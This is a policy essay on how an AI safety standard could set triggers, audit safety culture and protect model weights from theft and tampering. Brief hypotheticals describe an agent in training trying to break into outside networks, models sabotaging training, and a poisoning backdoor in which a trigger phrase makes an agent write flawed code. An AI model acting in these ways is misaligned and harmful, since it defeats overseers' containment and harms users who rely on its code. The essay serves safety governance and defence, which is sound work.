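Compute is the easiest criterion to check. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, so obligations can apply from the first day, and an auditor could compare the figure with hardware records. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. The chairs of the drafting group assumed that the Code's safety chapter would apply to about five to 15 companies, but in their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page they warn that hundreds of models may exceed the threshold within a few years. Raising the threshold would reduce that number, but it would not address a smaller model that becomes dangerous because its developer found a better training method or gave it powerful tools.

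A capability trigger is closer to what people worry about. But nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists, and even then test results depend on how hard the testers try. A developer that runs a weak test, such as the one-hour trial with volunteers, may therefore face lighter obligations. To offset this, the Code requires developers to allow for weak testing in their safety margins, but it doesn't specify how large the margins should be.

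Requirements can depend on intended use when a product has a clear purpose. Many of the AI Act's obligations, for example, apply to systems that companies intend for high-risk contexts such as medical devices or education (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). But the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee most of its uses, and a person planning a biological attack is unlikely to disclose the plan.

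A sensible standard would use compute to determine who has to test and capability to determine which safeguards they need. Use can remain the trigger for companies that build products on top of the model, such as medical products. The standard also needs a fourth trigger for changes made after the first assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 refers only to "significant" changes, but the Code gives examples of changes that call for an updated report, including further training, access to additional tools and more computing power at the time of use. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market.

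One objection is that nobody understands these systems well enough to grade them. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site by a member of a European standards working group, raises this objection to copying the levels that car makers assign to parts such as brakes and warning lights. Experts cannot estimate with confidence how bad a language model's failures could be, and the model has few separate parts to grade. The same article offers a good answer from biosafety, where laboratories study an unknown virus under the strictest level until they know how dangerous it is. A standard could likewise apply its strictest obligations to any model above the compute threshold, and relax them when tests justify it. Developers would dislike the cost, but would have a strong reason to test early and thoroughly.

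### A specimen clause

An auditor can use a clause only if it specifies a trigger, an obligation, the evidence the developer keeps, and what would count as a failure. The following example shows how a committee might write one for the fourth kind of trigger.

> **Reassessment before new access.** This clause applies when a developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model and plans to give it a tool, a permission or a group of users that the model's last full assessment did not cover. Before the change takes effect outside an isolated test environment, the developer shall repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities with the new access switched on. It shall not proceed if a result exceeds the limit set by law or the competent authority. If no such limit exists, the developer shall set one before the test begins, and a named person with no responsibility for research, products or sales shall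 approve it. The developer shall keep the dated limit and the reasons for it, the approver's name, the test plan, all results including those of abandoned runs, and the time the change took effect. The auditor shall obtain the log of access changes directly from the systems that control access and compare every entry with the test records. A change that took effect before its test was complete, or a limit dated later than the first result, is a major nonconformity.

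The clause lets someone else set the number, so it should comply with ISO's ban on performance levels. A developer could still set a lax limit if it found a willing approver in a country without a legal limit. But it would have to record who approved "ten in 20", and why, before seeing the results, and it could not quietly raise the limit to 15 afterwards.

The auditor compares every entry because a sample would miss too many violations. If a developer made 100 changes in a year and skipped the test for five of them, an auditor who picked five entries at random would miss all five violations 77% of the time. A script can compare all 100 entries in seconds.

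Agents may get new tools every week, and fully testing each one would be expensive, so developers would probably ask to assess similar tools together. This is reasonable for two calendar applications but harder to justify for a calendar and a program that can run any code. The committee would need to give examples of what counts as "similar" to avoid repeating the argument over "significant".

### Why the pillars must fail independently

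Suppose an agent in training starts trying to break into outside networks. Three barriers protect those networks. The developer has trained it to leave other people's computers alone, the test network has no route to the internet, and an engineer who sees the attempts can stop the run. If each barrier fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

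If 5% of each barrier's failures come from a single cause that disables all three at once, the probability of that happening is 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. Coincidental failures add less than one in a million, so the total stays at about one in 2,000. The disaster is then about 500 times as likely as it would be if the barriers failed independently.

Adding barriers does not help much in this situation. If the same cause also disables a fourth barrier, the odds stay at one in 2,000. They would fall to one in 100 million only if all four barriers failed independently, each one time in 100. Reducing the shared portion of failures from 5% to 1% would help more, cutting the odds to one in 10,000. These figures are only illustrative, because no reliable failure rates exist for any of the barriers, but they suggest that a standard should put as much effort into keeping the barriers independent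 as into strengthening each one.

Some shared causes of failure are technical. If one administrator's account can open the test network, edit the logs and download the weights, a thief with that password can get past several barriers at once. Theft of the weights is also a shared cause, because a thief who runs the model on his own machines avoids the developer's network controls and monitoring by its engineers, and may be able to remove the trained refusals with further training.

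Graded requirements can also make several safeguards depend on the same test. If a single capability test determines the level of security, the strictness of containment and the amount of redesign, a test that misses a dangerous capability weakens all three. This is another reason to base some obligations on compute, which does not depend on the testers' skill.

A standard can address many of these causes. It could require developers to list every person, account, test and monitoring tool that more than one pillar depends on, and to separate them or explain why they cannot. An auditor could then ask which accounts can both change an agent's network access and delete the record of the change. The Code already separates some responsibilities. A developer automatically meets its rule on responsibilities if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product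 development, with some leeway for small companies.

Culture is harder to separate from the rest. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns against treating it as one more component of a safety system, because culture influences which safety actions people see as available and legitimate. At a company where delaying a release damages careers, the engineer closes the ticket, the security team grants an exception for the launch, and the testers settle for the one-hour test. Culture can also improve safety. The paper cites research on "high-reliability organizations", where people have sometimes maintained strong safety records with unreliable equipment because they knew its weaknesses and managed them.

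## Can a standard require a safety culture?

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986 during a test for which the operators had switched off several safety systems. Later that year, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, used the term in their report on the accident. According to the IAEA (1998), the same group expanded on it in 1988 and published guidance in 1991. A second Chernobyl report in 1992 put more of the blame on the reactor's design and on the people who had not told the operators about its dangers. Designers and managers can therefore have a poor safety culture too.

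*From nuclear safety to railway safety culture lessons learned* (Rolina, 2018) quotes the 1991 definition of safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals" that makes safety an overriding priority, so that safety issues at a nuclear plant get the attention their significance warrants. This definition is hard to audit against because people who neglect a hazard usually think it is getting the attention it deserves. Other industries use other definitions. *What is safety culture?*, a page from the British rail safety body RSSB, lists several, including "the way we do things around here", and notes that none is universal.

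The IAEA later divided a strong safety culture into five characteristics, each with a list of attributes. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, an article on an aviation consultancy's website, lists the attributes of the first characteristic, which is that safety is a clearly recognised value. Some are documented, such as a business plan that reflects the importance of safety, while others are only beliefs, such as that "safety and production go hand in hand".

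### How the IAEA assesses culture

Assessors of safety culture compare surveys, interviews, documents and their own observations. The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* covers all four methods for security culture, a related concept concerned with theft and sabotage. The agency uses similar methods to assess safety culture.

Suppose assessors visit an AI developer whose policy lets any engineer delay a release. In a survey, 85% of staff agree that they could do so. In interviews, none of 20 engineers can remember anyone delaying one, and six mention a colleague whose promotion stalled after he raised a problem. At the launch meeting, the chair asks for objections when people are already closing their laptops.

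Any one of these methods would have missed most of the problem. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who advises assessors to look for conflicts between what an organisation does and the values it professes, and then find out what drives the behaviour. Observation is important because staff may answer honestly and still be wrong about themselves. An IAEA adviser says in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* that culture "often affects our behaviour unconsciously".

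Safety culture surveys work best when little depends on the results. If a developer could lose its certificate over poor results, its managers would have a reason to coach staff on their answers, and the staff would have a reason to go along. Rolina lists the role of regulators among the most debated questions in the field.

A standard could avoid this problem by requiring the assessment without requiring a good score. Outside assessors would visit, for example, every two years and report to the board. The certification auditor would record a nonconformity if the developer skipped the assessment, edited the report or did nothing about its findings, but not if the findings were bad.

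### What aviation requires

In 2013, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, adopted Annex 19, its rules on safety management. Under these rules, countries must require airlines, aircraft manufacturers, airports and others to run a safety management system with four components.

Suppose an airline starts flying to a mountain airport with a short runway. Under the first component, safety policy and objectives, it names an accountable executive, who answers for safety and controls the money, and appoints a safety manager. Under the second, safety risk management, pilots and planners list hazards such as tailwinds before the first flight, estimate how likely and severe the consequences are, and decide that only specially trained captains may land there. Under the third, safety assurance, the airline checks whether this works. It monitors flight data for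 late touchdowns and reassesses the route before switching to a larger aircraft. Under the fourth, safety promotion, it trains its crews and tells them what their colleagues have reported and what it changed as a result.

Most of this resembles the plan-do-check-act loop in ISO's standards, but Annex 19 goes further on discipline. It requires the safety policy to state which kinds of behaviour are unacceptable and in what circumstances the airline will not punish people. Without this rule, a captain who lands too far down the runway has good reason to keep quiet, and the airline may not learn that the approach is difficult until a plane runs off the end.

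People in aviation call this arrangement a "just culture". It protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who are reckless. The United States has had a version of it since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, can still find that a pilot broke a rule. But it does not fine the pilot or suspend her licence if the violation was inadvertent, she reported it within ten days and she meets a few other conditions. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

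An AI developer could copy aviation's separation between the people who receive reports and the people who punish. An engineer who accidentally gives an agent access to a live database would report it to an office outside her management line, which would pass on the lesson without her name. Anonymity would work less well than in aviation. NASA receives reports from pilots across the country, but if six people work on an agent, the other five will probably guess who wrote the report, so a ban on retaliation matters more than anonymity for small teams.

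### What an auditor would ask for

A standard can require the parts of a safety culture that leave records. The EU's Code of Practice already includes several of them in its commitment on responsibilities, but a certification auditor would need to know which records to check.

| Requirement | What the auditor would ask for | What would raise doubts |
|---|---|---|
| A named responsible executive | the appointment letter, budget, bonus terms and signed decisions for the last three releases | the executive also runs product development, or earns a bonus for releasing on time |
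| Authority to stop work | a list of who can halt a training run or a release, their technical permissions, and a log of every halt | nobody has used the authority in two years, or every halt needs a vice-president's approval |
| Protected reporting | the register of reports with dates of replies, the standard exit agreements, and later pay and promotion decisions for people who reported | the register is empty, or people who report tend to leave within a year |
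| Independent internal audit | the audit team's charter, its unedited reports to the board and a list of unresolved findings | the head of audit answers to the executive whose work the team audits |
| Resources | planned and actual staff, computing power and testing time for safety work | testing time shrinks whenever a release runs late |
| Incident reviews | the log of incidents and near misses, the reviews, and proof that the fixes are in place | every review blames one person and prescribes more training |

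A drill would test engineers' authority to stop a run better than a policy document would. The auditor could ask the engineer on call to halt a test run at night, then check whether her account has permission and how long the halt takes. The log of halts should also include false alarms. If a training run uses 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a false alarm that stops it for six hours costs $120,000. A developer with no such losses may have excellent engineers, or its engineers may stop a run only when they are certain something is wrong, which could be too late.

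Counts of reports are just as ambiguous. Suppose staff notice 100 hazards in a year and report 10 of them. The developer then improves its systems and its reporting channel, and the next year staff notice 50 hazards and report 20. Reports have doubled even though there are half as many hazards. A standard that set a target for fewer reports would penalize this developer, while a target for more reports would encourage staff to file trivial ones.

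Files don't show what an engineer expects to happen if she speaks up, whether her manager wants to hear bad news, or whether anyone believes the policy. Auditors can collect clues, though. If 19 of 20 reports are anonymous, employees probably don't trust the company to protect them. They probably do trust it if the last person to halt a run was a junior engineer who was later promoted. But one promotion proves little, and a company could arrange one if it knew auditors looked for it. Such clues belong in the culture assessment, where misreading them would not deprive a company of a certificate.

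### Columbia and Boeing

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during the launch 16 days earlier. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its report that August that NASA's culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam.

Foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had pictures, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. After the launch, engineers made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit and got none. They had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally have required proof that it was safe. One engineer wrote but never sent an email reminding his colleagues of the NASA posters that read "If it's not safe, say so".

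An auditor checking against the six requirements could have found some of this in advance. The budget showed that NASA's safety staff depended for much of their money on the programmes they were supposed to check. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster on another shuttle, and managers kept flying without resolving the problem. An auditor who read the incident file that December would have had good grounds to record a nonconformity. But the auditor would also have found safety representatives at the mission meetings and a formal route for raising concerns, and would not have found an unsent email in any register.

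The board found a cultural problem, but several of its main remedies were structural. It recommended a safety office with its own funding and an independent technical authority that would control safety requirements and all exceptions to them but have no responsibility for the schedule. The board evidently thought attitudes would not change much while the same people controlled both the schedule and the exceptions.

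An expert review found that Boeing's safety management procedures followed the ICAO and FAA models, but it also found problems with the company's safety culture. The US Congress ordered the review after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. The experts read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, conducted seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. They published their report in February 2024, seven weeks after a panel blew out of the side of another 737 MAX in flight. They found that the procedures and training were complicated and kept changing, which confused employees, and that not everyone understood their own role in the system. They also found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation.

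An auditor who read only the documents would probably have passed Boeing. But confusion on this scale isn't hard to find in interviews. If 40% of employees don't know how to report a safety problem, an auditor who asks five at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one of them. The auditor has to choose the five, because a manager would pick people who know the answer. A standard could therefore require auditors to interview randomly chosen staff without their managers present, and to treat widespread ignorance of a procedure as a failure to implement it.

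### What outside ratings can see

Two organisations regularly publish ratings of AI developers, though neither has an auditor's access. One of them, the non-profit SaferAI, rates frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A developer that adopted the best provision from any framework on each criterion would score 51% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. Developers could therefore do much better on governance by adopting provisions their competitors have already written.

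The frameworks were weak on several of the six auditable requirements. Nine scored zero on the requirement for an executive risk officer, and only Anthropic's scored well. Seven scored zero on internal audit. OpenAI's scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group. The group reviews test results and recommends actions, but the company's leadership can decide without it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains, including safety benchmarks, research and whistleblowing. They relied on evidence up to 3 June 2026, most of it public, and on a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators within a domain, and the institute averaged the grades. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, no company scored above 2.66.

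| Developer | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, governance | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 1.32 | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0.65 | F |

The two ratings agree on who leads but can differ sharply on culture. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% for its "speak-up culture" because its framework promises to protect whistleblowers. The institute's experts, who also considered how companies behave, failed xAI on governance as a whole. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for behavior, and note that xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. Their score for Anthropic is out of date because it applies to a policy the company replaced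 in February 2026.

Culture also has very little weight in SaferAI's totals. In the July 2025 score sheet reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), it makes up 10% of the governance score, and governance makes up a quarter of the total. Raising a developer's culture score from zero to perfect would therefore add 2.5 percentage points to its total.

The 2026 index compares what companies promise on whistleblowing with what they have done, much as Schein recommends. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The experts credited the better policies for offering anonymous channels and some protection from retaliation, but even the leading companies scored at or near zero on how they investigate reports and check that the system works. The experts found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent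 with their policies. Meta, for example, had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company. For companies with no known cases of retaliation, some experts saw nothing to evaluate and others noted the clean record, although a lack of known cases could also mean that nobody dares to complain.

The usual objection to both ratings is that they are based mostly on public documents, so they may reward good writing. The Future of Life Institute largely agrees. It cannot verify companies' claims, often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure, and warns that its method may undervalue safety culture. Its index also includes some questionable indicators, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Neither indicator reveals much about how the company treats an engineer who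 reports a problem.

The ratings still show which promises a company has not made. A company whose framework doesn't mention internal audit may have an excellent audit team, but nobody outside can hold it to keeping one. To find out whether a company keeps its promises, someone has to see the register of reports, the log of halts and the exit agreements. Outside reviewers at Anthropic may see some of these, but the company policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed limits the reviewers to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

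### The paperwork objection

Sceptics argue that a safety culture adopted to satisfy an auditor will consist mainly of paperwork. Boeing supports their case, since it had so many procedures that employees lost track of them. So do the SaferAI ratings, which gave xAI's framework 50% for "tone from the top", partly for stating that the company "seriously considers safety and security", a claim that is easy to write whatever the company's culture. Paperwork also does harm by taking time from the people who understand the hazards and giving the board a reason to stop worrying.

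This is a good argument against requiring values, mission statements and posters, but it is less convincing against requirements that change what happens to people who speak up. An engineer deciding whether to report a problem weighs the good that reporting might do against the damage to her career, and a company can reduce that damage without changing anyone's attitude.

Danish air traffic control provides some evidence that rules can increase incident reporting. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that required controllers to report incidents, protected those who did from punishment and kept their reports confidential. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network, the air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase was too large and sudden to come mainly from controllers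 becoming more conscientious, so the rules must account for most of it. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so fear of punishment may have contributed as much as the protection for those who reported. The increase also does not show that flying became safer.

Rules can also silence people. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. A standard could ban such clauses, and an auditor could check compliance in an afternoon by reading the templates and a sample of signed agreements.

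California's SB 53 already bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against staff who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But its protection against retaliation covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the engineer whose bug-fixing agent tried to reach a server outside the test network may not qualify. A standard could extend the protection to all staff and contractors, but it could not give them a right to sue. The penalty for retaliation would be a nonconformity and possibly the loss of the certificate.

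AI developers also have not agreed on what to report. An air traffic controller knows that two aircraft have come too close because the rules specify a minimum distance. An AI standard would have to list what counts as a near miss, such as an agent trying to reach a system outside its permitted network, a release before the safety tests are complete, or a manager granting an exception to a security rule. The engineer would then not have to judge whether her ticket was serious enough to raise two days before a release, because the standard would require her to report it, and her manager could not reasonably hold that against her.

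## How should a standard protect models from theft and tampering?

A developer with a healthy safety culture can still have its model stolen. Model weights are attractive to steal because they contain most of what the developer paid for. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids this expense and can run the model for an estimated half a cent or less per 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

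A developer can replace a stolen password, but it cannot recall model weights that a criminal group has copied to its own machines. The developer's monitoring and network controls do not reach the copy either. Google DeepMind (2025) said it added security levels to its safety framework because access to weights "allows removal of most safeguards".

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so they fit on a few hard drives but are large enough for a careful developer to notice them being copied out. Copying 2 terabytes takes about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the hardware caps the connection at a hundredth of that speed, copying takes 18 days, which gives staff time to read the alerts.

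### Tampering and insiders

Some attackers would rather alter a model than steal it. Suppose an attacker publishes hundreds of web pages in which a rare phrase always comes just before code with a hidden flaw. A developer collects the pages with the rest of its training data, and the finished agent writes sound code unless a customer's file contains the phrase, in which case it writes flawed code. The attacker doesn't need to break in, because developers take much of their data from public sources. The attacker could also bribe an engineer to change the training code, or swap the weights after the safety tests.

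Measures against theft stop only some of this tampering. After testing, a developer can compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and check the deployed copy against it every day. This would catch a swap but not the poisoned web pages, whose effect is already in the weights when the developer takes the fingerprint. To address those, a standard would have to require records of where the training data came from and tests for hidden triggers, although a tester who doesn't know the trigger phrase may well miss it. Requiring a second person to approve every change to the training code would make the bribe less useful.

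RAND's report covers only theft. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers sabotage, but its only specific measure against sabotage of training is checking the training data for signs of tampering. A standard based on either document would need to add the missing protections against tampering.

Insiders can both steal models and tamper with them, and the experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that they are a significant source of risk. A criminal group or intelligence service can bribe an engineer, threaten her, or get its own candidate hired. The Code calls for periodic integrity tests, training in recognising insider threats, and background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights. It also counts models that sabotage training as insiders, though agents that exceed their permissions are mainly a containment problem.

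Monitoring employees can damage the safety culture that a standard is meant to build. Software that flags an engineer for downloading test results at midnight would flag her whether she was spying or documenting a hazard. A standard could limit who sees such alerts and forbid managers from using them to identify who reported a problem.

### What an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate leaves out

ISO/IEC 27001 is the established management-system standard for information security. An organisation that follows it assesses risks to the confidentiality, integrity (freedom from unauthorised changes) and availability of its information. It then chooses controls and compares them with the 93 in Annex A, which range from staff screening and locked doors to logging and secure coding. The statement of applicability, the acceptance of residual risk and the certification audit work much as they do under the AI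 management standard.

The risk assessment method in ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, would be useful to an AI developer because it covers threats to the confidentiality and integrity of information. Theft of weights threatens confidentiality and poisoned data threatens integrity, so the method covers both without a new clause. Auditors also have many years of experience with it.

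But the organisation decides which attackers to defend against. One developer might assume that its most capable attacker is a criminal who sends phishing emails to thousands of companies. It buys email filters, gives its staff hardware security keys, and accepts the risk from foreign intelligence services because it considers an attack by them unlikely. Another developer might assume that a foreign intelligence service has already recruited one of its engineers, and spend two years moving its model weights to isolated machines. Both can obtain an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but the certificate won't show which attackers each developer can resist.

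According to RAND, general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels in recent years so that each organisation can tailor security to its own needs. This is reasonable when the organisation bears its own losses. But if an AI developer underestimates attackers, the harm may fall on outsiders, such as patients at a hospital that never bought its product.

### Levels defined by the attacker

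RAND's researchers drew on interviews with about 30 experts in security and AI to list 38 ways to steal model weights and estimate which attackers could carry out each one. They found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them. Some of these methods use cheap tools, such as a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. The researchers defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which includes the measures of the levels below.

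| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | multifactor authentication, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | professionals who make a moderate effort or look for easy targets | weights stored only on servers, encrypted transfers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | access only through software that makes copying hard, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
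| SL4 | leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protected hardware that shields weights while the model runs, four independent layers |
| SL5 | the most capable states in the few operations they give top priority | a completely isolated network for weights not in production use, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

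A developer's strong security in one place does not make up for weak security in another. If it defends its main servers well but forgets a copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine, a thief will take that copy.

RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed more widely about the two highest levels. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. It would be hard to settle this with evidence, because most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and a developer that has never noticed a theft may not have looked hard enough.

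RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. An industry group, the SL5 Task Force, is trying to make it possible. Its co-lead, Thiergart (2025), wrote in *Security* that about 40 people were working to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports over 50 participants, including staff from AI companies, data centres and chip suppliers. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has 43 controls, adapted from a US government catalogue of security controls. It starts with the buildings, hardware and workforce that developers would have to plan now to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

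In a follow-up report, RAND defined five similar levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Insights are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A rival with enough chips could use stolen insights to train its own model, even if the developer's weights were perfectly protected.

Attackers are also improving. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues for a national programme to reach SL5, partly because AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. Measures that would have stopped a crime syndicate in 2024 may not stop one that has a capable AI hacking agent. A standard should therefore define each security level by the attacker it must stop, as RAND does, and leave the list of measures to a technical body that can revise it every year.

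### What developers promise

METR's comparison of safety frameworks quotes what each company said about weight security as of December 2025. Google DeepMind's entry in the table is current to April 2026. The levels are approximate because most of the promises do not mention RAND's scheme.

| Developer | Promise | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | protection from most attempts by criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use untargeted methods | SL3 |
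| Microsoft | for high-risk models, protection from most cybercrime groups and insiders | SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | for misuse risks, "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | between SL2 and SL3 |
| xAI | protection from a motivated non-state attacker | SL2 or SL3, depending on the attacker's skill |
| G42 | at its highest level, protection from concerted attempts with state support | at least SL4 |
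| OpenAI | for models with "High" capability, practices such as threat modelling, access management and audits | none stated |
| Meta | at its highest risk level, access for a few experts, and protection as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable" | none stated |

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomes Google DeepMind's new security level but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgment. The attackers added at this level are much the same as those in SL3, so it is unclear why Google DeepMind did not adopt SL3. The company may not intend to use all of the SL3 measures.

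Anthropic's entry comes from a policy the company has since replaced. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new policy keeps the existing protections for all of Anthropic's models and names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic separates what it will do from what it recommends because, it argues, some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. Otherwise it might fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also cites RAND's finding that strong protection against states is not yet possible.

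Anthropic has a point, since a promise it cannot keep would not protect anyone. But Google DeepMind took a similar position in the version of its safety framework that METR quoted. It recommended SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google, and added that the whole field must take this on. Two leading developers have therefore named SL4 as the right level for some models without committing to reach it alone. If each waits for the other, neither is likely to reach it without an outside rule.

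The EU's Code leaves each developer to write its own "Security Goal", which must name the attackers it plans to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This goal resembles SL3 if the developer assumes the outsiders are skilled, and SL2 plus protection against insiders if it does not. An early version of METR's *Safety Security Framework*, an example of what a developer might write, went further and set SL3 as the minimum.

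The Code's list of measures is more specific and includes a register of every device that stores the weights, strong encryption, and a review at least every six months of who has access. A developer may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives, but it must justify them to the EU's AI Office. It must also explain how far its security matches international standards or guidance such as RAND's, so an official could at least ask why a developer stopped at SL2. The Code is weaker on outside checks, because it calls for independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and a developer with inadequate expertise may not recognize the problem.

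### A certificate with levels

Defence contracting shows how a fixed level can work. Under the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), each contract states which of three levels the supplier needs. Level 1 covers basic contract information, and the supplier assesses itself. Level 2 covers sensitive but unclassified material, such as technical drawings of an aircraft part, and has 110 requirements from NIST SP 800-171. Depending on the contract, the supplier assesses itself or hires an accredited assessor. Level 3 adds 24 requirements aimed at advanced attackers, and government staff assess the supplier. The Pentagon began writing these levels into contracts in November 2025.

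A supplier that does not reach the required level cannot win the contract. It also cannot drop a requirement that it judges unnecessary in its own risk assessment, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 would let it drop a control for that reason. It may start work with a few lesser requirements unmet, but it must meet them within 180 days.

CMMC would not be enough to protect a frontier developer's weights. RAND lists SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3 among dozens of measures for SL3, and SL5 requires protection equivalent to that given to Top Secret information. CMMC was also designed for documents that a supplier can lock away, whereas a developer has to use its weights to answer thousands of customers at once.

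CMMC's division of responsibilities is more useful than its list of requirements. The standard defines the levels, and the customer decides which one applies. A similar division could also get around ISO's ban on performance levels in management-system standards. A separate technical document could define the security levels, and a law could require SL3 for any model that might help a beginner plan a biological attack. The management-system standard could then require the developer to meet whatever level applies. The certificate should name the level and the models it covers.

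Assessors could test a developer's claim to meet a security level. The developer would place a dummy file the size of its weights on the real system, and an outside team would try to steal it. For SL3, the team should start with an ordinary employee's laptop and password, because that level is meant to protect against a disgruntled employee. A successful theft would show that the certificate is wrong, though a failed attempt would not prove that the weights are safe. The test works less well for SL4 and SL5, because few outside teams have the resources of an intelligence service.

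### Slower research and fewer outside eyes

Security measures take time from research. If 300 researchers each lose 20 minutes a day to extra approvals, the developer loses 100 hours a day, the work of about 12 people. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to perhaps a few dozen, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that researchers could work through software that lets them use the weights without copying them, which would considerably reduce the conflict between security and research.

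The experts also argued about limits on how much data can leave the system. Suppose a chatbot sends its customers 10 billion words a day, or about 60 gigabytes of text. A cap at that level would not inconvenience anyone, and a thief who used a tenth of it would need 11 months to remove 2 terabytes. A cap would work much less well for a service that produces video, because its normal traffic is so large that the cap would either block customers or leave enough capacity for a thief to use.

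A developer could also use security as a reason to keep outsiders away. Good safety tests may require access to a model's internal activity and to a version without trained refusals, and each additional person given such access adds risk. The Code requires developers to protect the model during these tests and outside testers to have adequate security of their own. A standard could let testers work on the developer's premises or through a monitored connection. It should also require the developer to record every access request it refuses on security grounds, with the reason, so that an auditor can see whether security staff or the product team made the decision.

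### Weights that anyone can download

The Code's security commitment ends once a developer publishes a model's weights, and it does not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. RAND likewise sees no value in guarding particular copies of a public model.

Open weights let a hospital or bank run a model on its own machines without sending patient or customer data to the developer. Researchers can also study the model without asking permission, which partly answers the concern about outside scrutiny. But NTIA, a US government agency, notes that open release makes it harder to monitor how people use and misuse a model. It suggests that takedown requests may work better for large models, whose users are more likely to rely on commercial data centres. Such requests would not help much against someone with their own data centre.

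The exemption for weaker models makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one he can download. But "inferior" capabilities can be hard to judge. A model may be worse than an open competitor at most tasks but better at designing viruses, so the comparison should cover each dangerous capability separately. The exemption also removes the Code's security measures against tampering, yet a hospital that uses the weaker model still needs to know that nobody planted a trigger in its training data.

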